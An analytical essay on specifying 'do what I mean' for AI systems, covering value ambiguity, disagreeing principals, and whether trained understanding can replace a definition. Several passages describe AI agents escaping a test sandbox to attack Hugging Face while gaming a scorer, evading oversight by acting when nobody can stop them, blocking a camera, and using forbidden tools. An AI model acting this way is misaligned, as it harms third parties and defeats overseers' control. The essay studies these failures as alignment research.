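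Another participant accepted that people's values depend on the path they take, but thought this mattered less than it seemed, because a system could pick at random from many worlds people would love and the result would still be very good. Someone else suggested limiting the reflection, since a person twice as clever, with ten times the information and thinking time, might give fairly stable answers even if unlimited reflection never led to a stable answer.

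These replies are persuasive where most paths lead to similar verdicts. For example, a dozen ways of reorganising the server's storage might all suit the team. But if the team has to decide whether to keep recordings of volunteers indefinitely, careful people could reach opposite conclusions, and picking an answer at random would impose one side's view on the other.

### Six targets for one request

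In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. They often lead to the same action, so the server example needs a few extra facts to tell them apart.

Suppose the archive disk is full and the system has to find space some other way. The user was thinking of the old test runs when they typed the request, but didn't know that a colleague's paper depends on them. If they had known, they would have given up a folder of their own downloads instead. In the past, the user has always made room by deleting other people's files. Another team's disk has free space that the system could take. The user's team also promised some volunteers that it would erase recordings of them after a year, and that year ended last month.

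| Target | What the system follows | "Make room on the server" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | Deletes the largest folder, whatever it holds |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means by it | Deletes the old test runs |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Deletes colleagues' files and spares the user's |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if they were rational and informed | Deletes the user's downloads |
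| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Takes the other team's space, so that the user loses nothing |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Erases the volunteers' recordings |

Gabriel finds faults with every target. Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose, as when an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and a very fast system will face choices that its user has formed no intention about.

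Revealed preferences are a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, because people seldom face them. They are also adaptive, so people who have had little may learn not to want more. A junior team member whose files others delete might never complain, because complaining has never helped. A system that learned from this behaviour would treat that person's files as the safest to delete.

Information and clear reasoning correct some mistakes, but a user who wants to hurt a rival may want it just as much after learning all the facts. Interests have a different fault, because something can be good for a person who isn't entitled to it. Gabriel's example is stealing, and taking another team's disk space is a mild case of it. He favours values, in the form of principles that let people direct the system within limits that protect others. He thinks the main difficulty is finding a fair way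 to choose those principles when people disagree about morality.

Each procedure for DWIM already aims at one of these targets, though usually only implicitly. DWIMAC follows expressed intentions. Gabriel puts the cooperative approach behind assistance games under revealed preferences, because the machine learns from what people do. The judgment of Christiano's overseer, who understands the situation and thinks for a few hours, is close to informed preferences. Measuring how accurately each system makes its own predictions could not show which procedure is best, because the systems would be predicting different things. The DWIM hierarchy on Arbital doesn't show this either, because it orders systems by how much of the user they model, and even a complete model of the user's wishes might not reveal what is in the user's interest.

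*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to use. The paper instead defines them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. A system could then ask about particular decisions, such as why the user kept the results of a failed experiment. "So that others can check our work" might be a value, but "because my manager was watching" probably isn't. This makes values easier to investigate, although the user may not know or admit why they made a choice.

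*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence of these, but a poor final target for an AI system. This also suggests why a user may have no preference about a new question: they haven't yet used their values and reasons to form one.

### Wishes that form when someone asks

Most methods for deciding when to ask assume that the user already has an answer. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers about interactive AI systems, mostly tools for creative work such as writing, coding and design. They sorted the systems by six aspects, or "facets", of intent:

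- **Grain:** whether the user specifies an end, an operation or a physical movement to copy.
- **Gap:** why the request leaves a detail open.
- **Commitment:** whether the system treats the request as a mere desire or as a settled intention.
- **Explicitness:** whether the user states the wish or the system infers it.
- **Provenance:** whether the user, the system or both determine the intent that the system acts on.
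- **Temporal scope:** how long the system goes on acting on it.

The facet that matters most for value ambiguity is the gap, a detail the user has left unspecified. A gap can have three causes. The user may be happy with any reasonable choice, they may have a definite answer in mind that they haven't expressed, or they may have no answer yet but would form one if they saw the alternatives.

The request about the server could leave all three kinds of gap. The user may not care which temporary files are deleted first, so asking about them would waste the user's time. They may know exactly which test runs they mean by "the old ones" and could say so if asked. But they may never have considered whether the results of failed experiments are worth keeping, and asking would help them decide.

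Ram and colleagues use the term "candidate steering" for cases where a system offers several options and the user picks one. They note that a different set of options would have produced a different intent. Suppose the system asks, "Delete the failed experiments or compress them?" and the user chooses compression. If the system had asked, "Compress them or publish them so that others can learn from them?", the same user might have chosen publication, and both answers could be sincere.

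This is a problem for the ask-or-act calculation, which gives each possible reading a probability of being correct. If the user hasn't formed a wish, no reading is correct until they answer. Whatever they choose then counts as what they meant, so a system could appear more accurate by steering users towards plans it can easily carry out. The previous section protected against manipulation by judging a plan on the user's verdict before the system influenced them. That doesn't work here, because the user had no verdict before the system asked.

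Ram and colleagues also warn of "induced" intents, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. They found that systems seldom record who contributed which part of a shared intent. A log could at least record that the system suggested compressing the files, but it would not show what the user would have wanted without that suggestion, and there may be no fact about that.

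The reviewed systems almost never distinguished a tentative wish from a firm commitment. A DWIM system needs this distinction because it can be certain what someone has in mind while the person is only trying out the idea. It might be 99% sure that the excited operator means helicopters, even though the operator is far from sure about going ahead. Ram and colleagues suggest showing a preview when a wish is clear but tentative, and carrying it out only when the user is committed. DWIMAC would therefore need to check when a wish is tentative, as well as when the consequences are large or the readings conflict.

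The review describes how designers treated intent and does not measure what users wanted. It also excluded tools for monitoring and operational control, so none of the systems was much like one that manages a server. But the distinction between unstated and unformed wishes doesn't depend on which systems were reviewed, and it applies to any system that asks questions.

### Fixing the intention in advance

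If a user's wishes can form or change during a task, someone judging the result can pick whichever version suits them. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterward. Unless someone has fixed the intention independently of the outcome, "almost any harmful consequence can later be described as 'unintended'." People can then explain every failure as misalignment, and no test could show that a system was aligned.

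Großmann's example is an imaginary AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what people wanted and knew then, the system might have been aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same system would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences. Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time. He argues that people should judge alignment the same way, against intentions or other targets fixed beforehand.

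Suppose the system deletes the test runs and a month later the colleague's paper fails without them. The user says, "I never meant you to delete anything that mattered." That fairly describes what the user would have wanted if they had known about the paper, but on the evening of the request they would have agreed to the deletion. The system's developer can also choose which version of the user's meaning to cite, and can reply that the user asked for space and got it.

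Establishing the user's intention beforehand is harder than writing down the request. Under a strict written record, a system that made room but caused the backup to fail would still pass. One solution would be to give several colleagues the request, the files and the messages as they were that evening, and ask them what the system should have done. They would have to answer without knowing what happened afterwards. If they agreed, their answer could serve as the test. If they disagreed, the request may have had no single meaning.

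Großmann's demand is compatible with the finding that some wishes form only when the system asks, provided the team fixes the intention after the system has asked its questions and before it acts. In DWIMAC, the user's "yes" to a plan summary records the intention at that point. But the record covers only what the summary mentioned, and it exists only for requests that triggered a check.

Over longer periods, AI systems can change the wishes by which people judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, a server system that always compressed old data might gradually lead the team to stop valuing the originals. The system would then be failing by last year's wishes but doing well by this year's, partly because it had changed what the team wanted. Fixing a date for the wishes makes the test possible but doesn't settle which date is right.

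### When principals disagree

Herd's basic target is "Doing what this guy means by what he says", which he calls a perfectly coherent goal in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*. That may be true if everyone knows who "this guy" is. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider people other than the user. On a shared server, the person who types a request may own none of the files it affects.

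In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd lists questions that the phrase "this guy" leaves open. What should a system do if its principal is missing or dead, and how should it recognise the principal as impostors become more convincing? If a group is in charge, how should it resolve conflicting instructions and securely pass authority to someone new? Herd is unsure how severe these problems are and doubts that they will stop developers. He worries more about jailbreaks, which are messages that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Anyone who found one could become a principal in practice, and training a system more strongly to follow instructions might make this easier.

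Weighing the wishes of several people is harder than weighing one person's conflicting wishes, though some people think it adds little technical difficulty because a system can do both in the same way, by asking how much each person cares. One person can decide which of their own wishes matters more, and usually has the right to, but when two people disagree, there may be nobody with the right to decide between them. The system also needs a common scale. If everyone rates their losses from 0 to 10, a person who calls every small inconvenience a 10 will get their way too often.

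Voting avoids the need for a common scale but can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three members of the team rank three plans:

- Ana prefers deleting the test runs, then deleting the recordings, then skipping the backup.
- Ben prefers deleting the recordings, then skipping the backup, then deleting the test runs.
- Cara prefers skipping the backup, then deleting the test runs, then deleting the recordings.

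Two of the three people would rather delete the test runs than the recordings, and two would rather delete the recordings than skip the backup. But two would also rather skip the backup than delete the test runs. Whichever plan the system chooses, a majority prefers another. A perfect model of all three people would predict this deadlock but not resolve it. Großmann cites more general results from voting theory that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

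The team could instead give everyone a veto. If each of 12 people has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a plan, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95¹², or about 54%. With 30 people, it falls to 21%. A veto would protect individuals well if doing nothing were harmless, but on this server the backup fails if no plan goes ahead.

Most teams would use a ranking of authority, in which owners control their own files and an administrator settles the rest. That resolves many conflicts if someone has chosen the ranking and the system can tell who is speaking. It doesn't protect people who have no place in the ranking, such as the volunteers in the recordings. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* made this criticism of instruction-following generally, arguing that a list of whose orders take priority, together with a list of forbidden actions,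 can't cover all the ways a request might harm others. The commenter argued that the system has to weigh those harms itself, which requires understanding and applying human values.

Herd agreed that such a system would need a good grasp of human values, and that developers might mix the two approaches. He still expected them to give instructions priority, because a system that put its own view of morality first would be harder to correct. A system allowed to overrule its principal to protect the volunteers might also overrule an order to stop.

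### Ways of working without a general answer

People who favour operational definitions usually try to manage value ambiguity without deciding in general which meaning counts.

One approach starts with the user's narrow, short-term wishes. The first version of the system would interpret ordinary requests with common sense, and could consider longer-term aims if the user asked. The operator who wanted a cure for ageing would get a conversation about how to make and distribute one, and could later ask what a wiser person would do with it. This fits Herd's view that people will prefer explicit instructions because they won't trust a system to infer wishes they haven't stated.

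A reader of *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* asked whether someone could simply tell such a system, "Take autonomous action to do the right thing," and leave it to work. Somebody has to decide how much freedom that instruction grants, and an excited operator might type it on the first day. The designer also has to make sure that the user can take the freedom back. A system told to follow the user's deeper wishes might dismiss "stop second-guessing me" as a momentary lapse. It would be safer to take every request for less interpretation literally, though the user's present wishes would then override the deeper ones.

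Another approach asks the user to choose between the competing readings. The system could show the operator a plan with helicopters, a plan for limited trials and a list of what might go wrong. This works well when someone would recognise the right answer but can't easily describe it. However, Ram and colleagues note that the options have to include the right answer. How the system selects and describes the readings can also steer a user who hasn't made up their mind. An option to reject everything helps only if the user realises that something is missing.

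Another option is to treat "what the principal wants" the way the law treats a fiduciary's duty to act in someone else's interests. Nay illustrates this with an AI financial adviser. Told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement, the adviser takes enormous risks. Its designers then tell it to maximise the chance of reaching a minimum comfortable sum, and it produces wealth that exists only on paper, because selling the assets would make their price collapse. Nay proposes keeping the comfortable minimum and also telling the system to act as the client's fiduciary.

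The added words refer to a legal standard, which differs from a rule such as "do not drive faster than 60 miles per hour." Lawmakers can write a standard with little effort, but people find it harder to know in advance whether an action will comply. Courts develop its meaning one case at a time. Nay argues that a system could learn from hundreds of thousands of decisions about how real fiduciaries behaved. Courts also give humans the final say, even on technical subjects that judges don't fully understand.

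Of the three approaches, this one deals most directly with the missing cut-off. A court can decide the case before it without a formula for where reasonable interpretation ends, as long as its decisions are consistent enough for others to predict the next one. A team could similarly keep a record of disputed clean-ups. One entry might record that deleting test runs less than 90 days old went too far, and another that compressing them without asking was fine. The system would then predict how the team would decide a new case.

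But adopting a fiduciary duty also means choosing among Gabriel's targets, because the duty gives great weight to the client's interests. Someone must also decide who the client is, and the server's users may dispute that decision. And courts usually rule after someone has suffered a loss, which is acceptable if the loss is a folder and the next case can benefit from the ruling, but too late if the first mistake is the irreversible release of a cure.

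### What a formula has to settle

A formal specification doesn't escape value ambiguity. It forces the designer to make choices that a procedure can make by default. To see which choices, let V*ᵢ*(*x*, *t*, *K*) be the rating that person *i* would give plan *x* after *t* hours of thought with knowledge *K*. One possible specification, written here only as an illustration, tells the system to choose the plan that maximises:

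Σ *wᵢ* V*ᵢ*(*x*, *t*, *K*)

The designer has to say whose ratings count, how much weight *w* each person gets, how long they have to think and what they know when they rate a plan. Suppose the user has no time to think and doesn't know about the colleague's paper, and would rate deleting the test runs at 0.9 and deleting their own downloads at 0.5. The colleague would rate the same plans at 0 and 0.8. If the two weights add up to 1, the system deletes the test runs when the user's weight is above two thirds and the downloads when it is below that. If the user knew about the paper, they might rate the test runs at 0.3 and the downloads at 0.7, and the system would delete the downloads whatever the weights.

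Wheatley's predicted veto makes the same kinds of choices. It gives all the weight to the person who typed the request, as they were at that moment, knowing only what they knew then plus the system's plan. Writing the formula makes these existing choices visible, so a colleague could object to having a weight of zero. A formula also meets Großmann's demand that people set the target before the outcome.

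The disadvantage of a formula is that it gives no answer until every blank is filled in, so someone must do this before the system can run. A procedure can start with a rough default and change when people complain, which is an advantage as long as they survive the mistakes and can still correct the system.

A formal definition can postpone some of the work by leaving the decision to someone else. Christiano's 2012 proposal leaves the final values to a hypothetical person, but he still had to pick the person and the conditions in which they think. A formula could also leave the choice to a fair process, as Gabriel recommends for choosing principles. Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that someone then has to define a fair process.

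Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and load whatever values people choose later. The technical method may limit which values they can load. A system built to maximise a total suits moral theories that add up benefits. It may be much harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some actions even when they would increase the total. The weighted formula for the server has this bias, because a large enough benefit to everyone else could always outweigh one person's objection.

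Even a narrow rule leaves room for interpretation when someone turns it into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Given the same real driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. Each program was exact, so the programmers must have resolved the rule's ambiguity themselves as they wrote the code.

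Formal rules avoid most of the dispute when nearly every reading supports them. For the server, one such rule might be that the system never erases the only copy of a file without its owner's agreement. This would prevent the careless deletions in the table without anyone having to choose between the user's intentions and their interests. But it would also let one member of the team keep the volunteers' recordings past the promised date by refusing to agree. The owner's consent would then override the promise, even if the rule's author never thought about the volunteers.

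## Whether trained understanding can replace a definition

A language model might take the volunteers into account even though the rule's author didn't. If someone asks a current model whether one member of a team may keep recordings that the team promised to erase, it will probably mention the promise, although no programmer gave it a rule about promises. It learned this, and much else about what people mean and object to, from text that people wrote. This knowledge may not be enough to replace a definition, because a system can have it and not act on it.

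### Understanding a wish without serving it

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* argues that a superintelligence may understand a wish perfectly and have no motive to grant it as the person meant it. In his example, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher objects that this can't have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate them.

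This could happen with the server. Suppose the disk holds 2,000 gigabytes and the designer scores each plan by the gigabytes it frees. The system correctly predicts a 99.9% chance that the user would object to erasing the disk, and a 1% chance that they would object to archiving 210 gigabytes. Neither prediction affects the score, so the system erases the disk. It might even use its knowledge of the user to wait until everyone has gone home and nobody can stop it.

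The designer can add the prediction to the score, with P(*x*) as the chance of an objection to plan *x* and *k* as a penalty:

score = gigabytes freed − *k* × P(*x*)

If *k* is 1,000, erasing the disk scores 1,001 and archiving scores 200, so the system still erases everything. Archiving scores higher only when *k* is above about 1,810. A more accurate prediction would hardly change this. Someone has to connect the prediction to the choice of plan and give it enough weight.

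A superintelligence could presumably choose a better score than its designers did. But Bensinger imagines it starting as a simple program that improves itself, so the designers have to write its goals before it can understand what they want. They could tell it to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to work them out, but that instruction also has to be in code, and the code can contain only their own rough criteria for "our real intentions". If those criteria are wrong, the system will have no motive to correct them by the time it can see the mistake. To get them right, the designers would already have to solve the problem they hoped to hand over.

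He also expected AI systems to become capable before they acquired good motives, because experience corrects errors of fact more readily than errors of value. Moving a file can reveal that a system predicted its size wrongly, but a system that values the wrong thing may never encounter evidence against it.

Bensinger also doubted that a machine could learn what sentences mean more easily than it could learn values. Language models have removed much of the basis for that doubt. He has since said that parts of the essay were false or confusing, especially the suggestion that designers could write an advanced system's goals by hand. The point about motive still holds, because something also determines a trained system's choices, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

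### The charge of incoherence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a system of this kind would contradict itself. He was criticizing well-known disaster stories, such as one in which a machine puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its programmers told it to make people happy. He found it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity yet believe that making people happy might involve doing something violently against their will. When explaining an earlier essay, he had said his claim was that a machine so incoherent about happiness would be incoherent elsewhere, including when people tried to switch it off. He denied arguing that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous.

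Loosemore lists reasons why any real reasoning system should doubt its conclusions. Abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, probabilities contain errors, and a search that stops early may give a different answer from one that runs longer. A superintelligence would know all this about itself. But in the disaster stories, it treats its plan as beyond question even when its programmers explain that the plan comes from a design error. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a system built on it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

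The machine can correctly believe that its programmers wanted something other than the drip and still choose the drip because it has the highest score. This isn't a contradiction, because the machine's belief about what they wanted is separate from its rule for choosing plans. Soares compared this to people using contraception even though they understand that sex evolved for reproduction. Self-doubt doesn't help much, because it might make the machine question whether the drip really gives the highest score, but not whether it should pursue that score.

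Loosemore has accepted that some planning systems would behave as the stories describe, but he thinks they would be too erratic throughout their development to ever become dangerous. The evidence for this engineering claim is weak. In the MONA experiment, the agent that blocked its camera was competent at pushing boxes. It was a toy system, but it shows that a machine can pursue the wrong thing without becoming bad at everything else.

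Loosemore's argument is stronger when he discusses "checking code", which would compare a system's goals with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a system maximising its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that must check before acting would rewire their brains before checking.

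As with the false server log, it matters whether the check uses the programmers' present verdict or a future one. The programmers would refuse the rewiring if asked beforehand, but a system that maximises their later approval has a reason to do it. A check that uses their present verdict can avoid the failure Yudkowsky feared, but the designer still has to decide what counts as an action and what counts as asking. Yudkowsky also remarked that people can make mistakes when they write code for "do what I mean", and that still applies.

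Loosemore blamed the disasters in these stories on one type of design, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and follows an explicit goal. He preferred systems in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. He argued that all known general intelligences, about seven billion people, are of this second type. Today's language models are closer to the design he preferred, and they handle context far better than the machines in the stories, but they may still acquire motives their designers didn't intend. A commenter on Loosemore pointed out that the stories were only illustrations. Designers can probably prevent any particular disaster they have thought of, but they can't expect to think of them all.

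### A judge that anyone can question

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this was real progress on specifying a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, which MIRI had described as a hard problem.

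Barnett distinguished a machine that understands people's values from a function that anyone can use to evaluate an outcome. The machine might give deceptive answers about what it understands, or none. GPT-4 roughly served as such a function for text, and he expected later models to do the same for pictures and other kinds of input. A designer could then ask the model whether an outcome was good and use the answer. Barnett also stressed that GPT-4 not only understood instructions but generally carried them out as the user intended.

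Barnett did not claim that this would make another AI system care about the verdicts. He argued that MIRI had expected two difficulties, and that one of them was turning out to be easier. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because its objective leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares presented learning an objective and pursuing it as separate parts of the problem, and was concerned about both. Barnett suspected that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they reached AGI, too late to make use of it. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such good language models so early.

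Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was about what a machine would have to want, not what it could predict. In reply to this line of argument, he described the difficulty as getting perhaps tens of thousands of bits of information about what people care about into a system's preferences. He used 13,333 yes-or-no answers as an illustration and said that entering them might even be easy. But a model that predicts people's answers has the information in its beliefs, and someone still has to get it into the system's preferences.

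A participant summarised Barnett's answer, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. On this account, if GPT can identify what is good, a short piece of code that queries GPT will point to all of that information, so the system's preferences need to contain only the pointer instead of 13,333 answers. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves part of the problem. Bensinger similarly asked what designers gain by consulting a model when they could already have a machine consult a person.

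Using a model in place of the person helps a good deal in practice. A person on the phone knows little about the decision, can't absorb everything the system knows, and would delay the system by minutes each time. A model can read the whole record and answer at every step. This largely removes Byrnes's worry that no real person could judge several plans a second, but not his other worry, that the model's judgments may gradually diverge from the person's.

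Participants in the debate never agreed on what MIRI had claimed, and Barnett himself thought that question mattered less than whether MIRI's present arguments are right. One source of confusion was that "human values" can mean either what people say when asked or what they would conclude after ideal reflection. GPT-4 was good evidence that a machine can learn the first, but much weaker evidence about the second, which is hard to test.

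### Searching for plans the judge likes

A model that predicts people's judgements well in ordinary cases may do badly when another system searches for whatever the model rates highest. This was Soares's main reply to Barnett. He accepted that GPT-4 could work out what to do if someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He said the hard part is finding concepts that remain good targets when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, and that answers to moral dilemmas don't contain those concepts. He added that small errors in a model's understanding of how people reflect could lead to large differences in what it finally recommends.

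How much the search matters depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose the real quality of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors follow another with a standard deviation of half a point. On average, the error then makes up this share of a plan's score above the mean:

0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 20%

The highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans would score about 3.6 points above the average, and about 2.9 of those points would reflect a real improvement. The judge would overrate the winning plan by about 0.7 points, but the search would still be worthwhile.

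Rare, large errors are more dangerous, as Armstrong's siren worlds showed. If the judge overrates one plan in 1,000 by 10 points, a wide search will probably find such a plan and choose it. Testing the judge on 100 ordinary plans would probably miss the fault. So a model can do very well on a list of moral questions and still be an unsafe target for a powerful search.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that developers don't need to build such a search. On this view, the aim is a system that follows instructions safely, which can tolerate many more errors in its motives. The system mainly needs to reject options for "rogue behavior", rather than have exactly the right long-term goals. For the server, it would need a firm aversion to disabling its controls or destroying other people's work, but its idea of an ideal disk could be fairly crude.

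The case for replacing a definition with trained understanding is persuasive for requests with a limited effect, which developers already train systems to carry out. This approach relies on the system recognising the options it should reject. Some of Barnett's critics expect it to fail when systems can make plans that people can't supervise, because training would no longer show which plans the system should reject.

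### Knowing the answer and doing something else

A model's knowledge does not always control its output, and the simplest evidence is ChatGPT's trouble with unrhymed poems. One user asked it every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme, and the poem nearly always rhymed. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT could explain rhyme and pick out the words that rhymed. When the user complained, it identified the rhyming words and then rhymed again. An older and much weaker OpenAI model wrote an unrhymed poem on its first attempt at the same kind of prompt.

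The user attributed this to training on people's ratings, which may have made the newer model fall back on the kind of verse that raters reliably liked. Another participant thought the newer model wasn't capable enough to keep track of every part of the request, but the older model's success counts against that explanation. These were one person's informal tests of models that OpenAI has since replaced, and by the end he had begun to see an occasional unrhymed poem. They still show why a designer can't infer what a model will do from what it can explain.

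The same method could help diagnose a mistake on the server. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's folder. The team gives a fresh copy of the model the request, the files and the proposed deletion, and asks whether the user would object. If the answer is no, the agent probably misread the intent, whereas a yes means that the system had the relevant understanding but that it didn't prevent the deletion. The test isn't decisive, because the question draws attention to the folder, while the agent may have been handling hundreds of other details at the time.

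A designer can also use that second answer to stop the deletion. Claude Code's auto mode does this, with ordinary software enforcing the judge's verdict whatever the agent's motives. This is close to what Barnett had in mind, and it answers part of Bensinger's objection, because someone has connected the understanding to the action. But it depends on the judge's accuracy, and Ji and colleagues found that the judge allowed most unsafe actions when requests were vague.

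### Intentions written in ordinary language

Language models learn to understand a great deal from text before developers train their behaviour, and at that point they are not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. This reverses the order Bensinger assumed in his argument about timing, in which a system would have to receive its goals before it could understand them. The developer can therefore state an aim in English and train the model using its own understanding of the sentence.

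In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method for training a model with written principles. The model criticises its own answers using the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training. OpenAI has described a related method that teaches models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about the relevant passages before answering.

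The documents that developers write for this purpose now contain something close to a prose definition of DWIM. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, its model, Claude, should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. The constitution describes staying within what someone has asked and authorised as part of good professional conduct. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, but take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

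Under the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should also consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording. The Spec treats scope more like a contract. Before a system works alone on a long task, it should agree with the user which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it should come back for approval. In the server example, the system would settle beforehand whether other people's folders are included, whereas Anthropic's text leaves more to its judgement of what a conscientious colleague would do.

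Both resemble Herd's "do what I mean and check", and both leave the hardest terms for the reader to interpret. For example, neither sets a numerical threshold for when a reading is too literal. The system interprets such terms using what it learned in training, much as people use their own understanding to follow a staff handbook. Trained understanding therefore completes the written definition rather than replacing it.

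The handbook comparison doesn't hold for how the text takes effect. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the grader judges to comply with the text, rather than making the text the system's goal. The grader is often another language model. If both models take "clean up old files" to include a colleague's archive, training will reinforce the mistake. If the system learns to produce reports that only look compliant, training may also reinforce that. A developer can reduce these risks by having people check some of the grades and by testing the system on cases unlike those in training, but reading the text won't reveal whether this has worked.

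### Agents that did more than anyone asked

This question matters in practice because AI agents can now take actions as well as answer questions. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) attributes this change largely to the "harness", the ordinary software around a model that controls when the model runs and gives it access to tools such as a browser or a bank account.

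The AI researcher Simon Willison spent two days with Anthropic's model Fable and called it "relentlessly proactive". He asked it to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. When he came back, it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. It also found the fault.

Fable understood the aim, and the account doesn't mention any harm. The case shows how much a request for an outcome leaves open about how to achieve it. Willison might have approved every step if Fable had asked, or he might have preferred a guess and a five-minute wait. Without knowing which steps he would have approved, we can't call the episode a failure to follow his intent. The same initiative would be more worrying if the tools could reach other people's machines.

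In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a far more serious case. Its agents were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in public products to measure what the models could do.

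The task included attacking computers, so the agents went wrong in which computers they attacked. They may have misread the test as including a real company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This fits better with agents pursuing a good score than with agents trying to do what OpenAI meant, but it doesn't prove that they understood the intended boundary and disregarded it. The safeguards were off, so the case is also weak evidence of how often the public versions would do such a thing.

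Schneier and Raghavan mention research in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. If the rule was clear and the system had read it, the system probably didn't break it by misjudging what the user wanted. Training such a system to infer the user's wishes better would therefore do less to prevent the problem than blocking access to the tool, and might help very little.

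### The Genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan propose to measure these failures with a "Genie coefficient", which would capture the gap between what a reasonable person would have taken a user's request to mean and what the AI system did. The name is a play on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality.

They think that more careful wording can't close this gap, and illustrate this with an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes, meaning the water in the cells of the eggplant. Nobody can list all such readings in advance, but a reasonable person can understand the question without a list.

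The measure would cover two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, follows the literal request but doesn't deliver what the user wanted. For example, when asked to stop spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie achieves what the user wanted but does damage in the process. For example, when asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers in the queue. The measure would exclude ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and attacks in which an outsider tricks the system.

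Each test would contain a tempting misreading or shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. Testers could give the same request in different contexts, so that the right action changes. If told to "make room on the server", the agent might be right to delete files when every file has a backup, but to ask first when one doesn't. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse and some tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Testers would run the same model in several harnesses to see which restrictions affect the results.

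Schneier and Raghavan want each failure weighted by its harm, but they give no formula. One that fits their description is:

G = (Σ *hᵢ gᵢ*) / *n*

In this reconstruction, *n* is the number of tasks, *gᵢ* is 1 if the system behaved like a genie on task *i* and 0 otherwise, and *hᵢ* is the harm done. Suppose one system makes ten trivial misreadings in 100 tasks, each with a harm of 1. Another makes one mistake in 100 tasks, erasing the only copy of a dataset, with a harm of 50. The first system fails ten times as often, but its coefficient is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

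They also want the score to reflect a system's worst behaviour, which requires repeated runs. An agent that deletes the dataset in 5% of runs has a 95% chance of passing a single run, but about a 40% chance of deleting it at least once in ten independent runs. Testers would also have to measure usefulness, since otherwise a system that refused every task or asked endless questions would get a perfect score.

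The proposal is an operational definition, and it assumes much of what advocates of a formal definition want defined. Judges have to agree on what the request reasonably meant and on how much harm each failure does. They may not agree in the case of the excited operator who orders a cure for ageing. A test could leave out cases on which the judges disagree, but then it wouldn't cover the requests where a definition matters most.

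The reasonable-person standard also covers more than the user's intentions. Someone who badly wants a concert ticket might be delighted by an agent that cheats the queue. That agent would have done what the user meant, but the Genie coefficient would still count it as a golem. In Gabriel's terms, the measure combines the user's expressed intentions with values that protect other people. That may be the right measure for a product, but a low score would not show that a system does whatever its user means.

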